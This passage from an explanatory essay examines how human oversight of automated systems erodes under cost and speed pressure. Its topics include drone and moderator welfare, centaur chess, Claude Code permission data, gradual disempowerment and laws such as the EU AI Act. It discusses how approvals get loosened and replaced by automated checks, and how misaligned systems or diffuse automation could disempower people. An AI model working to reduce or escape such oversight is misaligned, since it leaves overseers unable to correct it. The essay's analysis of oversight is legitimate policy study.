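Operators who supervise a machine from inside it can also be hurt in its accidents. Uber's records from September 2016 until just before the Tempe crash list 37 crashes and incidents involving test cars that were driving themselves. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, 25 times from behind, according to the NTSB. An empty car would have had the same damage without putting an operator at risk. Vasquez was not injured in the Tempe crash.

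Teleoperation was partly meant to protect operators by letting them sit far from the radiation, the deep water or the enemy, and it clearly reduces physical danger. Researchers have also studied whether it replaces that danger with psychological harm, most closely in the crews of military drones, who may watch a person on video for days and then see that person die.

Chappelle and colleagues surveyed 1,084 US Air Force drone operators and reported in 2014 that 4.3% had symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). That was lower than the 10 to 18% usually reported among military personnel returning from deployment, but several times the rate of under 1% in the operators' medical records. Because a diagnosis can threaten a career, some operators may hide symptoms from doctors but report them in a survey, and others may hide them in both.

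Otto and Webber (2013) used medical records to compare 709 Air Force drone pilots with 5,256 pilots who had flown conventional aircraft and been deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. Each year, 25.0 per 1,000 drone pilots received a new mental health diagnosis or counselling, compared with 15.9 per 1,000 of the other pilots. After the researchers adjusted for age, earlier problems, length of service and number of deployments, the drone pilots' rate was only 1.1 times that of the other pilots, and the difference could easily have been due to chance (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 1.5).

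On this evidence, drone pilots had about the same mental health as other pilots and were in far less danger of being shot down, so working at a distance almost certainly reduced their total risk. Much of their distress seems to have had ordinary causes. In an Air Force study made public in 2011, almost half of the crew members reported high work stress, and their main complaints were long hours and frequent shift changes, which an employer can fix without changing the aircraft. These figures exclude the people on the ground, who may face more attacks if an attack no longer endangers a pilot.

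Review work has produced more worrying reports. Social media companies employ moderators to look at posts that software can't judge reliably, including videos of murder and child abuse. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. The settlement covered more than 11,000 people, an average of less than $5,000 each before legal costs. In Kenya, a psychiatrist examined 144 former moderators and diagnosed PTSD in all of them, according to court documents that became public in 2024. Because these moderators were suing Facebook's owner and its contractors, their diagnoses don't show how common PTSD is among moderators in general, but 144 cases from one workplace is a large number.

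AI developers need similar work done. Time magazine reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya had read and labelled passages about sexual abuse, violence and self-harm so that OpenAI could build a filter for its chatbot. They worked for a contractor and took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour.

This kind of review does move harm from viewers to moderators. If a moderator removes a video that 10,000 people would otherwise have watched, far fewer people are exposed to it. But each of those viewers would have seen one such video, while the moderator may see hundreds in a week. Review therefore reduces total exposure but concentrates it on the moderator. Limits on daily viewing, blurred images and software that removes the most obvious cases would reduce both the total and the moderator's share.

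Hardly any of this applies directly to people who approve an agent's commands, because a request to delete a folder is tedious rather than traumatic. They are more likely to suffer exhaustion, worry about blame and a gradual loss of skill, but there don't appear to be good figures for how often these happen. Remote assistants for driverless cars may be in between, because most of their requests concern cones and parked lorries but some will involve a car that has just hit a child.

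### Which risks shrink, move or appear

The table compares five designs with an agent that does similar work unsupervised and obeys whoever runs it. The entries are judgements based on the evidence so far, and assume an ordinary employer that gives its operators little protection.

| Design | Active loss of control | Misuse by the operator | Blame | Injury or distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that only advises | Shrinks a lot | Shrinks, because people have to do the work | Changes hands, to the person who took the advice | Little change |
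| Agent that asks before each action | Shrinks if approvers read the requests | Little change, because attackers approve their own requests | Changes hands, to the approver | New: exhaustion from constant requests |
| Agent that works while someone watches | Shrinks if failures are slow and visible | Little change | Changes hands, to the person watching | New: monotony, and collisions if that person is inside the machine |
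| Teleoperated machine | Shrinks most when the machine only copies commands | Shrinks, because each machine needs an operator's time; a hijacked link is a new danger | Changes hands, even when delay or a poor picture caused the accident | New: distress at what the operator sees, though far less danger than working on the spot |
| Shared control of a prosthesis | Shrinks, because the person chooses when to act | Little change | Changes hands, to a user who may not have caused the movement | New: injury if the machine guesses the user's goal wrongly |

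## Whether human-operated designs last under pressure for speed and low cost

A permission prompt or a remote driver can reduce risk only while it is in use. The system's owner can often remove the person later with a small software change, and usually has a reason to, because people are slow and expensive.

### Why tools tend to become agents

The writer Gwern Branwen expects competition to push people out of most systems. He argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will be more intelligent than tools and worth more to their users.

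Users mostly want a result, and advice is a substitute for it. Someone who asks Google Maps for a route wants to be at the destination, preferably without driving. Keeping a person involved also slows the work down, and this delay matters more as the machine gets faster, which engineers call Amdahl's law. For example, if an agent needs 90 minutes for a job and a person spends another 10 minutes approving its actions, approval takes 10% of the total time. If the agent becomes ten times faster and approval still takes 10 minutes, approval takes more than half of the total time.

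| Agent's speed | Agent's time | Person's time | Total | Time saved by removing the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 90 min | 10 min | 100 min | 10% |
| 10 times as fast | 9 min | 10 min | 19 min | 53% |
| 100 times as fast | 0.9 min | 10 min | 10.9 min | 92% |

The person takes the same amount of time in every row, but the share of time saved by removing them grows from a tenth to almost all of it. Branwen gives the example of high-frequency trading, where if a human overseer accounts for half of the delay in each decision, speeding up the rest of the system can at most double its speed. He thinks no firm in that business could stay profitable with many people in the loop, which makes it hard for anyone to step in when something goes wrong. In 2012, one such firm, Knight Capital, lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes because of faulty software.

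A company can also reduce the person's 10 minutes without removing the person, for example by asking them to approve one plan instead of fifty separate commands. Amdahl's law is therefore a stronger argument against frequent approvals than against human control in general.

Branwen's second reason is that a system learns more when it can act. Suppose a program has to find a plastic's melting point to within a thousandth of the possible range. If it can choose each test after seeing the last result, it can halve the remaining range each time and finish in 10 tests. If it only gets results from random temperatures, it may need about a thousand. AlphaGo first learned to predict people's moves, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. Branwen adds that a tool trained only on records of expert work can be dangerous in unusual situations, because experts avoid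 the worst mistakes and so leave no examples of them in the records.

These are better reasons to let a system act during training than to let it act for customers. AlphaGo could safely try terrible moves because it only lost simulated games, and in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol a person placed its stones on the board. Many of the other "actions" on Branwen's list also happen inside a computer, such as choosing which part of an image to examine. A company can train a system this way and still sell it as a tool. It needs to let the system act in the real world only to get information that simulations and records don't contain.

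He also gives a short proof that agents are never worse than tools, since an agent can always choose to only report. He assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when only reporting is better. The proof leaves out the harm an agent could do while it is still learning this, such as deleting a company's contracts.

Branwen accepts that laws, fear of rare disasters and the risk that many systems could fail at once may slow the spread of agents. Eric Drexler, who proposed comprehensive AI services, argued in 2019 that narrow tools would win for economic reasons anyway. Others argue that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a fixed body of data, which requires no agency. That may be true, but the same model can power either a tool or an agent, so customers' preferences matter more than the source of its intelligence. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement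 to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that companies are building agents because their users want them.

### Chess teams

Chess has the longest record of what happens to a human partner as the machine improves. In 1998, the year after he lost to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which each player consults a computer. Between 2005 and 2008, a series of "freestyle" tournaments allowed any combination of people and programs. According to *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024), these mixed teams, known as centaurs, outperformed both the best people and the best machines. The human players said they could tell where they were better than their program, even though it was superhuman overall.

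Freestyle teams' advantage over computers alone may have been smaller than the tournament results suggest. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later program, Stockfish 4, to judge 850 freestyle performances and a similar number by computers alone in the same years. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move. But when Regan ranked performances by the average size of their errors, the teams did slightly worse than the computers.

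The human partner's job also kept changing. In Branwen's account, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters picked from moves suggested by several programs. From about 2007, he says, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Choosing between programs that disagree has recently become useful again, but Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) reports that a program now makes that choice.

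Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, explain that a weaker partner can become a liability because, when the machine's move is nearly always better, a person has few chances to improve it but just as many chances to make it worse. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that adding a person tends to make results worse when the AI is better at the task. Ciancarini and Pareschi think people can still contribute at a higher level by setting objectives, choosing programs or handling exceptions. They cite a 2023 study by Krakowski and colleagues, which found that once strong chess programs were available, skill at chess became less useful and skill at selecting and tuning programs became more useful.

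Shoresh found that people might still help choose better moves. He combined a program that imitates human players with a much stronger engine, and the pair had a lot of potential to outplay either one alone. But software combined the two programs, so the experiment doesn't show that a real person would know when to overrule the engine.

In correspondence chess, players have days to think about each move and may use any program they like. Jon Edwards won the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, recalls that a few years earlier he could still win through research. In one game he found a winning endgame that the engines of the time had missed. In the next world final, 126 of the 136 games were draws, and ten players shared the title. Tani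 (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, records that the other ten games were wins because a former champion had died during the tournament.

No engine entered that final alone, so the results can't show that the people contributed nothing. Near-perfect play by both sides also usually ends in a draw. But if human judgement still made much difference, the better players should have won at least a few games.

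People may stay useful for longer in other work than in chess, where the rules fix the goal and a program can do the whole task without human input. A developer who tells an agent to "clean up old branches" knows which branches they meant, and the agent can't work that out through more computation.

### One operator per machine

Suppose an operator costs $30 an hour. A remote driver who steers one car adds $30 to every hour it runs, as much as a driver inside it would. Keeping that car running day and night would take more than four full-time drivers, since a week has 168 hours. An assistant shared by 43 cars, roughly Waymo's ratio, adds about 70 cents an hour per car. One shared by 400 hotel robots, a number in the range Cognicept's chief executive expected, adds less than 8 cents an hour per robot.

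These figures suggest that companies will move quickly away from one operator per machine, and that they can use recordings of the operators to train their replacement. They also suggest that the pressure to cut operators eases once each person oversees many cars. Going from one car per person to 43 saves $29.30 an hour, but going from 43 to 86 saves only another 35 cents. Companies could therefore keep a small human staff for a long time, though each member would have much less control over any particular machine.

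A shortage of people, like a shortage of money, can lead organisations to reduce human control. Branwen reports that the US Air Force has found it very hard to hire and keep enough drone crews, and he expects the shortage to push it towards autonomous drones. Uber removed the second person from its test cars for a similar reason.

### How users loosen control

Users of AI agents give up control without any instruction from an employer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervised its coding agent, Claude Code, up to early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from when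 the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.)

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns also grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, although the typical turn still took about 45 seconds. Anthropic's own staff intervened 5.4 times per session in August and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

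The comparison between new and experienced users may exaggerate how much individuals change. It covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the February report had averaged about five a day. These users may have been unusually willing to trust the agent from the start. Claude Code also asked for approval by default then, so some of the rise could come from people finding the setting they would have chosen on their first day.

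Anthropic reported in August 2026 that, by June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing permission that let some commands run without a prompt. This share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Nearly all of these users had allowed either any command or any script in a particular programming language, which has much the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks switched off.

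On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode, its automated check, the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans. Enterprise customers could still choose, though Anthropic intended to change their default too. In October, it announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. Customers have a commercial reason to accept this. Among Team and Enterprise users, those with auto mode submitted about 25% more finished code changes, but they had chosen the mode themselves and may have been more productive already.

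Auto mode takes away the veto of people who used to approve each command, but it adds some control for people who used to run the agent with no checks. It also ignores standing permissions that are broad enough to let any code run. But people who had already set the agent to run unchecked by default could keep that setting, so auto mode may not have reached some of the users who needed it most.

Other companies have made the same trade-off. The code editor Cursor has a similar automated reviewer, which blocks about 4% of the actions it examines. Cursor says only about 7% of conversations in this mode interrupt the user at all.

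### Erosion or better-placed control?

Anthropic interprets the February figures as a change in how users supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users approve each step and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. The approvals that experienced users gave up probably added little protection, judging by how few dangerous commands the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused.

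Users also seem to keep the decisions they care about. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions and estimated that people made 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. The agent took about 12 actions for each instruction from an expert, compared with five for a novice. Sessions by people with at least intermediate knowledge of the task succeeded 28 to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. Claude did the classifying, so the figures are rough. Still, if the people who delegate most understand the work best, carelessness can't fully explain why people delegate.

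The interruptions are weaker evidence of safety than they look. Experienced users still interrupt only 9% of turns. The most common reason, given in 32% of cases, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. The second was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users stopped it because they had all the help they needed. Danger was not among the five most common reasons, although some corrections may have prevented harm. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

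Human control does seem to work better at the planning stage than over individual commands. But control over the commands has passed from the user to software that Anthropic designs and updates, rather than to a better-placed person. That software may catch more mistakes than the user did, but a fault in it affects every user at once, and most users can't inspect the software. Researchers could measure how much supervision experienced users provide by planting dangerous commands in sessions that run without prompts and counting how many the users stop in time. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

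Anthropic concludes that governments should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. Anthropic sells the agent and would benefit from having no such rule, but the evidence on routine commands supports its conclusion. The case is weaker outside programming. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to test before release, whereas checking an agent's work in law or medicine may take as much expertise as doing it. Even in its customers' own products, at least some human involvement was visible in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, and both figures are probably too high.

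### From one product to a whole society

Each of these steps is small, and most are sensible. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that many such steps could permanently deprive humanity of its influence, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. They called this "gradual disempowerment".

*Position*, the conference version of their paper, argues that people influence the economy, culture and the state both through explicit choices, such as voting and buying, and because institutions need them. A government that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and officials has to keep them reasonably content, whatever its constitution says. If AI systems do most of the work and taxes on the companies that own them fund the state, elections may continue, but the government has less reason to care about voters. Loss of influence in one area can then speed up its loss in another, for example when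 companies run largely by AI spend their profits on lobbying.

This is passive loss of control across a society, and competition drives it. A firm that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose customers to one that doesn't, even if the managers of both firms would prefer human control.

The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the leaders of states and of the top AI companies are unlikely to lose power unless their AI systems are misaligned, meaning that the systems pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Ordinary citizens could lose influence, according to the essay, but a few people would then hold the power rather than no one. The essay also treats culture as less of a concern, because people who let AI-made entertainment exploit them would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing.

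Supporters reply that the danger doesn't require misaligned AI in the usual sense, because each system could do what its developer wanted while the combined result was something nobody wanted. A leader who insisted on understanding every decision could also fall behind a rival who simply followed AI's advice. Some critics expect citizens to keep their share of the wealth through stock ownership or taxes on AI, but both remedies require a state that continues to protect the claims of people whose labour it no longer needs.

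*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies the assumption of uninterrupted technological progress as another weak point in scenarios of this kind. If progress stalls, institutions may continue to need people for a long time.

The records of coding sessions support only the first step of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, that people delegate more when delegation works. They don't show that people can't take the work back. A programmer can turn the prompts back on in a second, but a country whose civil service had forgotten how to run a tax system might need years to rebuild that ability.

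### Rules that keep a person in place

If competition pushes companies to remove human oversight, a law that applies to all of them could preserve it. The EU's AI Act comes closest to this. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems, but the form of oversight can vary with the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so a person doesn't have to approve every decision. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Most coding agents are not high-risk systems under the Act, so Article 14 doesn't apply to them.

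The high-risk rules were due to take effect from August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, and it wanted to reduce the burden on business. Lawmakers can thus yield to the same pressures as companies, though more slowly and in public.

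The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't go as far as keeping a human in the loop, although people often cite the directive as a rule that does. Senior officials generally have to review and approve any weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, once before development and again before use. Some defensive systems are exempt from this review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it when there is an urgent military need.

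Even a firm requirement for a human decision might not give people much control. The Straits Times points out that AI can greatly increase the number of potential targets and cut the time between finding a target and attacking it from hours to minutes or seconds. An officer could therefore approve every attack without having time to examine any of them.

In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court. Within days, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. Because Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass review, Anthropic's contract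 would have been stricter than government policy. But a supplier can maintain such restrictions only if its customer can't easily switch to another supplier.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that current models weren't reliable enough to control them. Like Karpathy's case for partial autonomy, this part of Anthropic's argument for keeping a person involved gets weaker as the models improve.

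The agreement on nuclear weapons looks more durable. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use them. Neither country gives up much by promising this, because there are very few such decisions and an error would be catastrophic for both. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of five incoming American missiles was false. But the statement is not a treaty, has no means of verification, and covers only the decision itself. A president with a few minutes to respond might still rely entirely on an AI system's assessment of whether an attack was under way.

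### Can a human-oversight rule do harm?

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, thinks rules requiring human oversight can be worse than having none. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they mostly relied on people to provide oversight that the evidence suggests they can't provide. He also argued that the promise of oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can justify adopting a questionable algorithm because an official has the final say, and then blame the official when it goes wrong.

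A 2016 court case shows how this might happen. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score when sentencing, even though the company that made it kept the method secret. One of the court's reasons was that judges were free to ignore the score. If judges usually follow such scores, that freedom protects defendants much less than the court assumed.

Green would require the agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before using it. The public could then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This would keep human control but move most of it from the individual official to the institution.

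One reply is that lawmakers can write better rules. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), accepts that overseers are often unreliable and proposes institutions that don't take their competence or motives for granted. He distinguishes people whose input is required for a decision from people who correct decisions afterwards, because the two groups need different kinds of support. Inspectors could also use Sterz and colleagues' four conditions to check whether an official has the time, information and authority to disagree.

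Another reply is that accuracy isn't the only reason to involve a person. Someone who loses a benefit may want an official who can listen to an unusual story and make an exception. That is a good reason to offer an appeal, but it doesn't require an official to sign every decision beforehand.

The evidence for Green's first criticism is strong where people answer many routine requests, and weaker where they review a few clear ones. His claim that oversight legitimises bad systems is harder to test, because researchers would need to know which systems a government would have rejected without oversight. His remedy would be useful even if that claim were wrong, because a company that had to show how many planted errors its reviewers caught would learn whether to rely on those reviewers.

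### Where people have kept control

Airliners still have pilots, but their cockpit crews have shrunk. In the middle of the twentieth century, a long-haul crew could include a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer as well as two pilots. Automation and better instruments replaced everyone but the pilots. Regulators have so far resisted reducing the number of pilots at the controls. In 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded that leaving one pilot alone at the controls during cruise could not yet be shown to be as safe as having two.

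There is also less financial pressure to replace pilots than remote drivers. If two pilots together cost $500 an hour and the aircraft carries 180 passengers, they add less than $3 an hour to the cost of each seat. Removing one pilot would save an airline some money, but much less per passenger than a taxi company saves by removing a taxi's only driver. And because every airline must follow the same rule on crew size, none loses business to a competitor with a smaller crew.

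Users of prosthetic arms will probably keep choosing their own goals, for a different reason. Manufacturers have no commercial reason to automate the choice of which cup to pick up, because they don't pay for the user's time and an arm that picked up objects the user hadn't chosen would be useless. Better software may still take over more of each movement.

Human control has also lasted in ordinary tournament chess, even though a program on a phone could beat any of the players. People want to watch other people play, and the rules forbid outside help. The ban lasts only because organisers enforce it, since secretly consulting a program would give a player an enormous advantage. Kenneth Regan, who measured the freestyle teams, is better known for statistical methods for detecting such cheating.
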